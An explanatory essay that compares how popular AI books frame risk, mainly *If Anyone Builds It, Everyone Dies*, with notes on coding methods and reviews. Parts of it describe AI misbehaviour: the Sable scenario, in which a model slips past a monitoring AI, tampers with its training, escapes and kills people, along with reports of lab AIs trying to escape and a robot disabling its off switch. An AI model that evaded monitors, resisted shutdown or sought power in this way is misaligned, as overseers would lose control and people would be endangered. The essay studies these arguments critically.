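# How popular AI warnings and technical safety research present risk, and what this does to public support for policy

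## What are popular AI warnings and technical safety research, and how can their accounts of risk be compared?

Popular AI warnings are books, journalism and films for a general audience whose main message is that artificial intelligence (AI) may do serious harm. Technical safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Writers of popular warnings have to convince readers who may never have thought about the matter, while safety researchers have to convince colleagues that a particular method works or fails.

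A clear case of a popular warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone anywhere builds an AI smarter than humans, everyone will die, almost certainly and soon. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds at 99.5 percent and Soares "above 95 percent". Technical safety research usually makes a much smaller claim. Researchers might, for instance, train a language model to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears, then measure how often a monitoring program catches it. The result is a detection rate for one model under one set of conditions, which is useful to people whether they think extinction is likely or absurd.

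Some people write both popular warnings and technical work. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* recounts that Yudkowsky and Soares came to their book from research on alignment, the problem of getting an advanced AI to act in line with human interests. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote one of the top-ranked AI textbooks and also wrote *Human Compatible* for general readers. Five Books' *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books*, a reading list updated in November 2026, includes *Human Compatible* alongside titles that focus on AI's promise, so not every popular AI book is a warning.

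### Frames and agendas

Comparing popular AI warnings with technical safety research requires something both contain. One candidate from communication research is the frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. Entman (1993) sets out these four parts in *Framing* and illustrates them with American news during the cold war. Reporters identified certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems. They traced them to communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggression, and commended US support for the other side. A single sentence can contain several of these parts, and many texts omit one or more.

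Yudkowsky and Soares do all four. The problem is that everyone would die, the cause is whoever builds the machine, the moral judgement is that nobody could reasonably go ahead, and the remedy is an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, meaning work on the most capable systems. A paper on monitoring might have a problem (the model hides faulty code), a technical cause and a technical remedy, but no moral judgement.

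What a frame omits matters too. Entman points to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the first programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as certain to let 400 die, 22 percent preferred it.

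In *Framing Theory*, de Vreese and Lecheler point out that scholars share no single definition of a frame. Their own definition, a "central organizing idea or story line", is looser than Entman's. Entman's is easier to apply because a reader can look for its four parts one at a time. But Entman is explicit that identifying a frame in a text doesn't show how the text will affect its audience. Readers bring their own beliefs, so the frame may not influence them.

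Agenda-setting is another kind of influence. It affects an issue's salience, meaning how high people rank it among important problems, rather than what they want done about it. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this idea on the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, then compared their answers with the news available to them. The emphasis on issues in major news items and the emphasis among voters correlated at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

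McCombs and Shaw said that figure did not prove the effect. Their tables list only five main issues, and editors and voters may both have been reacting to the Vietnam War. Later work moved from the salience of issues to the salience of their attributes, which Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe as a step towards framing. The older distinction between an issue's salience and people's opinions about it is still useful for AI, because a bestseller could make AI a higher public concern without persuading any readers to support a ban.

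### How to count what a text emphasises

Content analysis means sorting texts into defined categories by fixed rules, so that researchers can count what the texts emphasize and others can check the count. Researchers first choose a sample. McCombs and Shaw chose nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that a pretest had shown to supply almost all the political news in Chapel Hill, and analyzed their coverage from September 12 to October 6. For books, the sample might be every non-fiction title on AI that reached a certain bestseller list in certain years. The most discussed books would be a poor sample, since they may well be the most alarming.

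The next choice is the unit, the piece of text that gets a code. A news story is a natural unit, but books are harder to code. If a coder gives a whole book about extinction one label, the label will leave out its chapter on jobs. Coding each paragraph separately avoids this but makes a wordy author look more worried than a concise one.

Then the researcher writes a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for applying them. McCombs and Shaw had 15 categories. They counted a television story as "major" if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. The rule is good because a stranger could apply it. A codebook for AI warnings would need an equally clear rule for classifying, say, a passage in which an AI seizes a power grid and nobody dies.

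Two coders now work through the same passages without conferring, and compare results. McCombs and Shaw reported agreement above 0.90. A bare percentage of matches flatters the coders, however, because two people ticking boxes at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Take an invented case in which two coders read 100 passages and decide, for each, whether it warns of extinction:

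| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 passages, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each coder has answered yes to half of them. If both had scattered their yeses at random, they would both land on yes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both on no with the same probability, which makes chance agreement 0.5. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the coders achieved:

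kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Some researchers would consider that just acceptable. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, two coders sorting survey comments aimed for agreement of at least 0.60 and reached 0.68 on one set of codes and 0.706 on another. After they discussed their disagreements, tightened the definitions, dropped codes that had no support, and tried again, the first figure rose to 0.816 and the second fell to 0.606.

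Kappa also tends to be lower for rare categories, even when observed agreement is the same. Suppose the coders in the invented case still disagree on 20 passages, but both find extinction in only 5 and both find none in 75. Observed agreement is still 0.8, but each coder now answers yes 15 times in 100, so chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa drops to about 0.22. A harm that authors rarely mention is therefore difficult to code reliably, even for careful readers.

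Two coders can agree perfectly even when the question they are answering is useless. Entman complained that coders often only count positive and negative statements, as though every statement influenced the audience equally.

### Five questions

A reader can put the following questions to a bestseller, a news story or a research paper:

1. Which harm comes first?
2. Who or what causes it?
3. When does it come?
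4. How certain is the author?
5. What remedy does the author ask for?

The first, second and fifth are Entman's problem, cause and remedy. Timing and certainty are additions, and they replace his moral judgement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a study of a coded sample of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, provides some evidence for that change. A group of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI and the premises behind each, and two human coders checked the output for thirty speakers. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of human power), the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, so they would answer a question about moral judgement the same way. They disagree about how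 fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

The answer would be different for AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion-chatbot company, cites measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepts the measurements but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question. Their disagreement is mostly about values, so the answer to the first question has to include what the author thinks people lose, in more detail than just "loneliness".

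Certainty is probably the hardest of the five to code. In *The Rhetoric of Non-Knowledge in Popularizations of Artificial Intelligence*, a close reading of two bestsellers, Meyer (2025) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim in *Homo Deus* (2016) that "we can nevertheless be sure about the general direction of history". About four hundred pages later, Harari asks readers to take his scenarios as "possibilities rather than as prophecies". Unless the codebook specifies which kind of passage takes precedence, one coder could reasonably mark the book as certain and another as open-minded.

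### Four hopes and four fears

The first question needs a list of harms. The usual starting point is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), which surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. Control determines whether people get the hope or the fear. The percentages in the table come from a separate survey of 1,078 people in the UK, reported in *Scary Robots* by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal. They show how many of the respondents who had heard of AI had encountered each fear in the media or in conversation.

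| Hope | Fear | How the hope goes wrong | Had met the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity | People lose their identity and become more machine than human | 13% |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence | Machines take the jobs, and people become redundant | 55% |
| Gratification: AI fulfils every desire | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to each other | 20% |
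| Dominance: power over others | Uprising | The machines turn on the people who built them | 44% |

These fears correspond to harms discussed throughout the debate, though none matches exactly. Inhumanity is one form of identity harm, which is damage to people's sense of what makes them human, valuable or themselves. The survey question covered only AI that enhances human bodies, but people can suffer identity harm without any change to their bodies, as when an illustrator no longer sees any point in drawing.

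Obsolescence covers both job loss and deskilling, the decline of a person's or an occupation's abilities because a machine does the task. The survey wording combined over-reliance on machines with the replacement of humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. Cave and colleagues admit that this overlapped with their wording for alienation, so the 55 percent figure is uncertain.

An AI uprising corresponds to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The word "uprising" suggests rebellion, which loss of control does not require. Yudkowsky once wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," and added that people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

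Some harms hardly fit the scheme. Present harms, such as bias, fraud or injury to children, have no row of their own. Concentrated power appears only as the hope of dominance, seen from the side of whoever holds the weapons. But more of the British respondents were concerned about AI that strengthens the military (34 percent) than were excited about it (17 percent). Other scholars have also reworked the scheme. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, a reply, reinterprets all four pairs in terms of gender.

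### What researchers have coded, and what they have not

No published study seems to have drawn a sample of popular AI books and coded it by fixed rules, as McCombs and Shaw did with campaign news. This is odd, given how much research exists on nearly every related topic.

Researchers have studied news coverage the most. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classifies the harms in news coverage from around the world, and *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) used human coders to classify 74 Swedish articles. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used computers to analyze millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three ongoing disputes, over how developers make AI, whether it has anything like a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. They describe the existing large-scale research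 on AI discourse as "relatively small".

Beentjes's master's thesis, *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)* (2023), also searched fiction by computer, using one word list for helpfulness and another for doom. *From Paperclips to Bombs* tracks how risk framings shifted on LessWrong, a specialist forum that Yudkowsky founded, and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyses 14 texts by AI executives. On the research side, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) applies a fixed codebook to papers on AI safety and AI ethics. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) is a large study of bestselling books, including AI titles, but it analyses reader reviews to see whether readers suspect that a machine wrote the book.

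That leaves Meyer's close reading as the nearest thing to a scholarly study of popular AI books. It compares Harari's *Homo Deus* with *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark. Both men warn of superintelligent AI that nobody can control. In Meyer's reading, Harari presents the end of *Homo sapiens* as inevitable and casts his readers as victims of a world too complicated for them. Tegmark describes a range of futures, some pleasant, marks his guesses with "I think", and invites readers to help choose. The contrast is persuasive because Meyer quotes enough for a reader to check it. But some of Meyer's judgments, such as the claim that Harari's rhetoric encourages populist thinking, are one critic's opinion, and no second coder checked them.

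There are also only two books, and both predate ChatGPT. A close reading can show that an author makes a claim and how much weight the author puts on it, but not how common the claim is. Most popular AI books may put extinction first, but establishing that would take a sample that nobody appears to have drawn.

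## How do popular books present loss of control and extinction?

Writers who fear the same catastrophe can want very different things done about it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) contain most of the arguments that AI could escape human control. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), worry more about people misusing it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the older arguments and add a demand for a worldwide ban. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has a book due in January 2027. Comparisons of the five books rest on close reading of the first four and only on publishers' descriptions of Hinton's.

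### Where the arguments come from

Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. He reasoned that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily have good goals, and could be devoted to something as pointless as making paperclips. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. Such a machine would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone needed the solution. But he thought human-level AI might take years or centuries, and he warned in his preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

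In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls his own discipline an existential threat to humanity. He blames the practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues regardless of everything else people care about. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if someone turns it off. Russell wants to rebuild the foundations of AI so that machines pursue human objectives while remaining unsure what those objectives are.

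A small calculation shows why the uncertainty might help. Suppose a robot is considering a plan that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner, every value being equally likely. If the robot simply goes ahead, the plan is worth +10 on average. If it gives the owner a chance to switch it off first, she will do so in the 40 percent of cases where the plan would hurt her, and those cases are then worth zero. In the other 60 percent the average value is +30. So the robot can expect

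0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18

and it does better by leaving the switch alone. A robot that felt certain the plan was worth +10 would gain nothing by waiting. The sum assumes that the owner knows her own interests, and that engineers can build this kind of uncertainty into a machine in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can do that with present methods.

Suleyman and Bhaskar put misuse first in *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. He treats AI and biotechnology as one wave of tools that will get cheaper and spread until a small group could engineer a pandemic. Governments might then respond with so much surveillance that their citizens lose their freedom. His remedy is containment, which combines technical safety work, audits, control over the supply of chips, and international agreements. According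 to its cover, the book was a New York Times and Sunday Times bestseller.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book's title leaves out the condition that the superintelligence is built "using anything remotely like current techniques", which Yudkowsky and Soares state on *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of the book's website. They don't say that a safe superintelligence is impossible. Soares went through the steps of the argument in a podcast interview, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025).

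Soares starts from the idea that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, knew what their code did. Today's engineers understand the process that adjusts billions of numbers in response to data, but not what the finished numbers do. Soares compares them to animal breeders who know the pens and the pairings but can't read the DNA. If a chatbot threatens a journalist, nobody can fix it by finding and deleting a line of code.

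Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems will end up with goals nobody intended. Their main support is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people reproduce, yet people use contraception, join monasteries and found start-ups. An observer two million years ago could hardly have predicted these behaviours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from training. A company that rewards a model for pleasing its users would get one with some other goal, which happened to please users during training.

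The book illustrates this point with a story about a chatbot called Mink, which the blogger Scott Alexander retells in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company trains Mink to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, locks people in cages and makes them chat all day and act delighted. Yudkowsky and Soares then add complications. Mink might prefer artificial chat partners and so not need people. It might respond more strongly to strings of gibberish than to conversation, much as people respond to opioids. Or it might come to prefer angry partners, for reasons no one can reconstruct. They call the last of these a big complication, but Alexander notes that it is no stranger than a peacock's tail.

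Soares argues that an AI with odd goals would be deadly if it were also powerful, because more resources help with almost any goal and it would compete with people for them. It could kill people without hating them, as builders kill the ants on a construction site. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, asks whether a superintelligence would share the appetite for consumption that he associates with American capitalism. Soares assumes only that extra energy and material are useful, which doesn't require such an appetite. A better objection is that some goals are modest. A machine that could finish its task and stop wouldn't need the whole planet, so Soares's argument works only if training rarely produces such machines.

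For extinction to follow, the AI also has to defeat humanity. In one of the book's parables, gods play a board game with species as their pieces. The god of the hominids says that victory is close. The scorpion-god objects that hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see how their bodies would ever produce rocket fuel. Soares compares people trying to predict how a superintelligence would beat them to people in 1800 trying to plan against a modern army.

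Soares argues that people can learn from failures, as they do with other technologies, only while the AI is weak. If a safety method fails on a system strong enough to escape and seize resources, they can't try again. The book compares this to a spacecraft that engineers can't repair after launch. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already appeared to try to escape, and even to kill their operators when researchers made that falsely seem possible. Soares cautions that the systems may only have been role-playing.

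Yudkowsky and Soares blame the companies racing to build superintelligence. According to Ethics Unwrapped's summary, they think clever people join in because of money, the hope of glory, and the optimism common in new sciences. They are much less sure about timing than about the outcome. Soares told Bateman that superintelligence could arrive this year or take ten years, though probably not twenty.

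### The story of Sable

The middle section of the book is a story, offered as one example of how things might go. A company called DeepAI lets its new model, Sable, work on hard mathematics problems using all the company's chips at once. A smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts about self-improvement, but Sable drifts into a way of reasoning that the smaller AI doesn't recognise, and decides to escape. DeepAI plans to release only a weaker consumer model, but Sable manipulates the training process so that its own plans end up in that model.

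Copies of the consumer model find each other online. They steal the numbers that make up the original, rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency, and recruit people, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable still needs humans to keep the data centres running, so it doesn't kill them yet. It releases a virus that causes what feels like a light cold and, a month later, an average of twelve kinds of cancer per victim. People hand over more computing power in return for cures. Sable works out how to make itself smarter without losing its goals, and then no longer needs humans. People may die simply because waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

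Alexander found this unnecessarily dramatic. He had worked on *AI 2027*, another scenario, in which companies gradually hand control to a misaligned AI because it makes economic sense. He mainly objected to the method DeepAI uses to make Sable much smarter, which is to run it on more chips. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had invented a technology that made everything happen the way they expected. He wrote that they should argue for such jumps if they believe in them.

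Rob Bensinger, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that they based the jump on o3, an OpenAI model that had just done surprisingly well on a reasoning test. He also described the story's progress as gradual, because Sable gets stuck for a while at around human level. So two well-informed readers would answer differently if a codebook asked how fast the danger arrives.

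A story like Sable's, or the one that opens Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, can make an unfamiliar danger easier to imagine but not more probable. Each added twist makes the story itself less likely, because one more thing has to happen.

### The ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading powers to sign a treaty that stops the development of more capable AI. They posted a draft online, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and warn that they aren't policymakers and that the numbers are guesses. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance which system will be the first to meet this definition, so the draft limits computing power.

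| Operations used in training | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers share their code in advance with a new international agency, which can pause the work |
| More than 10²⁴, or more than 10²³ when training an existing model further | A ban |

States would also have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities that the agency monitors. The limit in the book is half as high. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit makes the training limit harder to break. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would have to run without a break for about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Anyone trying to break the training limit outside the monitored facilities would therefore need a long time or many hidden chips. Better algorithms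 could undermine these limits by getting more capability out of the same computing power, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into them as well.

The treaty would ultimately depend on military force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, says that if a state insists on pressing ahead despite the ban, signatories may have to attack it, even at the risk of war. It cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But it says force should rarely be needed, because leaders who understand the danger won't want to die either.

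That expectation depends on leaders being nearly certain of extinction. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to gamble if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's longer proposal, also appeals to governments that put the risk at "only" 10 percent. A 10 percent risk of extinction may well be enough to justify a treaty, but more states would be tempted to cheat than if they were nearly certain of extinction, so inspectors would have more work.

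MIRI acknowledges in its proposal that the political will doesn't yet exist. Alexander thought the book spent too long on how to monitor chips and too little on how to bring a treaty about, since major countries have already shown they can run arms control once they agree on it. The book mostly recommends ordinary politics, asking leaders to signal that they would join a treaty and everyone else to talk, vote and protest. Its website collects pledges for a march in Washington, which will be scheduled only if 100,000 people sign up.

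### Different remedies for a shared fear

Viking plans to release Hinton's book, *Smarter Than Us* (Hinton and Barss, 2027), in the United States on January 26, 2027. The publisher's description includes a version of Soares's point about the ants, that superhuman systems could be dangerous without hating people, because people might simply be in the way. But it also says Hinton thinks nobody can or should stop AI's advance. According to the description of the British edition, Hinton and Barss think human survival depends on making AI care about people's wellbeing, and they call for safety research, regulation, international collaboration and accountability from companies in the meantime.

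| Authors | Leading harm | Cause | When | Certainty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Loss of control | A capable AI with the wrong goal | Unknown, then fast | Low | Solve the control problem first |
| Russell | Loss of control | Machines with fixed objectives | Sooner than people think | Moderate | Redesign AI |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Misuse | Cheap, powerful tools that spread | Already starting | Moderate | Containment |
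| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | Companies racing with methods they don't understand | Probably within 20 years | Very high, if anyone builds it | A halt, by treaty |
| Hinton and Barss | Loss of control | AI that pursues its own goals | Sooner than Hinton once expected | Moderate | AI that cares about people |

Another reader could easily place Russell or Suleyman a step higher or lower on certainty. The remedies are easier to tell apart, and they follow from what each author thinks people can still control. Russell believes engineers can choose what a machine pursues. Suleyman hopes institutions can slow the spread of dangerous tools, even if they can't prevent it. Hinton has given up on keeping superintelligent machines subservient but thinks people might still get them to care about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that caring is a goal like any other, and that nobody knows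 how to train a chosen goal into a machine. If they are right, Russell's and Hinton's plans fail for the same reason, and the remaining option is halting AI development.

### How reviewers received *If Anyone Builds It*

The book was on the New York Times bestseller lists dated October 5, 2025, for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-book nonfiction. It also reached number eight in nonfiction on Apple Books, and number two in the UK, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. These ranks don't show how many copies it sold or how many buyers finished it.

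Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were mixed, including on whether it is a good read. Williams found it brisk and entertaining, while Transformer's *Book Review* called it a chore that ought to have been a wake-up call. In Johnson (2026), *AI Book Club recording of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, members of a reading group gave it three to three and a half stars and disagreed about its parables. One member, worn out by conflicting books about AI, was glad to have a story read to her. Another thought the stories diluted the argument and that an article would have been enough.

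The most common serious complaint is overconfidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in The Times Literary Supplement that things are worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the book suggests. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but acknowledged that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

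The philosopher William MacAskill made this point most forcefully. He expects people to have help from AI, since researchers could use systems of roughly human ability to align slightly better ones, then use those to align the next, and so on. He doesn't see how anyone can be confident that all such work will fall short and that only a global moratorium would make a difference. He puts the risk between 1 and 10 percent, which he considers far too high, and he wants governments and researchers to try many partial measures at once.

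Bensinger replied that slower progress would help only a little, like falling off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Because researchers don't yet know how to align a superintelligence, he compared giving them more time to giving alchemists ten years to make gold instead of one. He also argued that MacAskill's hopes all need to come true, and that people should treat even a one-in-ten chance of failure as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing.

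Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, objected to this defence. He told Bensinger that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around a much stronger claim, that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, without justifying it. Bensinger answered that whether the risk is 20 percent or nearly 100 percent matters much less to MIRI than whether governments act. That is a reasonable position on policy, but it doesn't justify the book's title.

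MacAskill thinks the strong claim could also do damage. He once tried to persuade a donor to start funding AI safety. The donor was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on it, but believed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, thought this was a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear it. This is a single anecdote, and MacAskill is only guessing that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big factor.

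Other critics say that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly engage with people who disagree. Publishers Weekly noted that the book presents very few opposing views. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier found the book less coherent than the pair's earlier work and accused them of being unable to change their minds. MacAskill had hoped to see how a decade of progress in machine learning had changed their views, and was disappointed.

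Bensinger replied that the book does deal with modern methods, including companies' own safety plans, and that the online supplement goes further. The book leaves out the debate about how fast AI will improve because its authors think the conclusion is the same either way. Max Harms also defended the book, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier responded that the book's case might be plausible without a radical break in AI progress, but that she couldn't see the argument that it was certain. MacAskill disagrees with the book on the same point. If progress is gradual, people will be working on the problem with better tools than they have now, and a book that predicts certain death has to explain why those tools won't be enough.

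The last complaint is that the book uses analogies in place of evidence. The science writer Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that it fails to make a scientific case. Ethics Unwrapped found its parables plausible on the surface but hard to assess, though it acknowledged that anyone writing about a technology that doesn't exist faces the same problem. A member of Johnson's reading group pointed out that nobody could prove the Sable story false. MacAskill objected to the analogy with evolution because engineers have many tools that natural selection lacked.

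Bensinger accepts that they do. He says the comparison was only meant to illustrate one point, that what training rewards and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing are only loosely connected. He restates the argument without evolution:

1. Training for success tends to produce many internal drives, which happen to balance out at success in training.
2. Current AI systems already show strange and conflicting drives, even when companies are trying hard to make them normal.
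3. Companies' fixes tend to hide these drives without removing them, so that a restriction can hold in English and collapse when a user switches to Portuguese.

This is a better argument than the parables because researchers can test it, for example by checking whether a fix still works in another language, or whether an unwanted drive remains after training meant to remove it. If the results supported Bensinger, they would show that present methods leave AI systems with goals that nobody chose, but not that a later system will be able to kill everyone or have a reason to.

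## What do popular books say AI does to skill, work, identity and power?

Many popular AI warnings describe harm from AI that works roughly as its owners intend, without superintelligence or loss of control. For example, a doctor might get worse at spotting tumours, or a programmer might spend all day checking code that a machine wrote. Researchers can already look for some of these harms, which they can't do for extinction. Comparisons between these books rely on interpreting their arguments as authors, reviewers and publishers present them. There is better evidence on whether people lose skills, including several large experiments.

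### Skill and work

In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Nicholas Carr argues that people lose skills when automation leaves them fewer chances to practice. His main example is the airline pilot, who handles the controls for only a few minutes on a typical flight. Pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it, but they still have to take over when the software fails, which is when they most need the skill. Carr also thinks that people who trust a machine stop watching what it does. He blames designers who give the machine as much of the job as possible. He would keep autopilots but have designers leave people enough of the hard work to stay in practice, for instance by handing control back to the pilot from time to time.

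Cory Doctorow, a novelist and journalist, focuses more on who is in charge. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) takes its title from automation theory, in which a centaur is a person helped by a machine. Publishers Weekly gives the examples of someone riding a bike or wearing a hearing aid. A reverse centaur is a person who has to help a machine. Doctorow's examples are a driver who must deliver all day without stopping, a warehouse worker who gets no food or bathroom breaks, and a programmer who has to produce impossible amounts of code.

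The same software can make a worker a centaur or a reverse centaur. A programmer who decides when to ask an AI for help is a centaur, but if her employer fires half the team and tells her to check everything the AI writes, she becomes a reverse centaur. Doctorow thinks this explains much of the argument about whether AI tools are any good, because people who call them useless have usually had a boss impose them, while people who love them can choose when to use them.

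Doctorow blames an investment bubble. He says AI companies have lured investors with hype and accounting gimmicks that inflate their revenues. To justify the investment, the companies need employers to believe that AI can replace workers, and employers who believe this may fire people even if the AI does their jobs badly. Doctorow expects the bubble to burst, cause damage rivaling the pandemic recession, and leave behind cheap models that run on personal computers and do tasks such as transcription. His remedy, according to Salon (2026), is to pop the bubble and salvage what people can. Pennisi (2026), in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*, quotes his advice to readers who want the good without the bad: "you need to switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses."

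The point about reverse centaurs would hold even without a bubble, because a hugely profitable AI industry could still sell employers the means to run people like machines. The idea is also useful to the AI safety movement, which Doctorow distrusts. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by a fan who had just finished a course on AI safety, challenges his cynicism about the movement. Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on a human to check its work, and someone with an impossible amount to check won't catch much.

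### Identity

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI to a mirror. She told Publishers Weekly that it is "not showing us the face of our future, but our past." Her example is a hospital algorithm that helped decide which severely ill patients to treat first. It learned from American medical records showing that Black patients had received fewer follow-ups and inferior medicines, and it repeated that neglect.

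For Vallor, AI harms identity when people mistake the reflection for a mind and measure themselves against it. A hospital might, for example, start rating its doctors on correct diagnoses per hour because it can compare them with software on that measure. Patience with a frightened patient wouldn't count toward their rating, and doctors might eventually stop seeing it as part of the job. Vallor doesn't oppose AI, but she wants people to regain the confidence to decide for themselves what it is for, because a machine that has learned from the past can't tell them how to do better.

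Harari is more worried about who writes the stories people live by. In *Nexus* (2024) he argues that AI is an agent that can make decisions and come up with ideas on its own, whereas the printing press could only copy what people gave it. Humans have always lived by religions, currencies and nations that other humans invented, and he thinks an alien intelligence may soon invent them instead. He also warns of computer networks that constantly watch and score people, who then learn to live for the score. He wants a ban on bots that pose as people, and institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes. In a close reading of his earlier *Homo Deus*, Meyer found that Harari presents the end of *Homo sapiens* as inevitable, but in *Nexus* Harari tells readers that the outcome depends on their choices.

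People can feel this sort of harm without a theory to explain it. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a software engineer who dreads hearing his colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" When he does, Anthropic's AI produces an impressive solution within minutes. He doesn't mind the solution, but he minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. He still has his job and, presumably, his skill, so the harm is neither job loss nor deskilling.

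### Company power and hype

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires. She argues that the companies take writers' and artists' work without asking, pay people in countries such as Kenya very little to sort disturbing text, and claim land, water and electricity for data centres, and that they justify this by promising a future AI that will benefit everyone. Hao still supports some AI, preferring smaller systems that communities build for particular tasks.

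Linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the promise of AI is a swindle, and that both the people selling it and the people predicting doom exaggerate what the technology can do. According to Kirkus Reviews (2025), they consider daily harms more serious than a robot apocalypse, such as facial recognition picking out people of colour as crime suspects far too often and gig work replacing careers. They don't expect AI to take most readers' jobs, but they think it will make those jobs "a lot shittier". They want readers to ask awkward questions, refuse bad tools and make fun of the hype.

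Bender and Hanna's low opinion of what AI can do is now out of date. They accepted that machine learning had been useful on a modest scale, for things like spell-checking and medical images. But in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, 36.9 percent described using AI for work they previously couldn't do. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is a con. They don't undermine the prediction that jobs will get worse, though, because a job can also get worse when the AI is good, as it did for the engineer in Jacobin.

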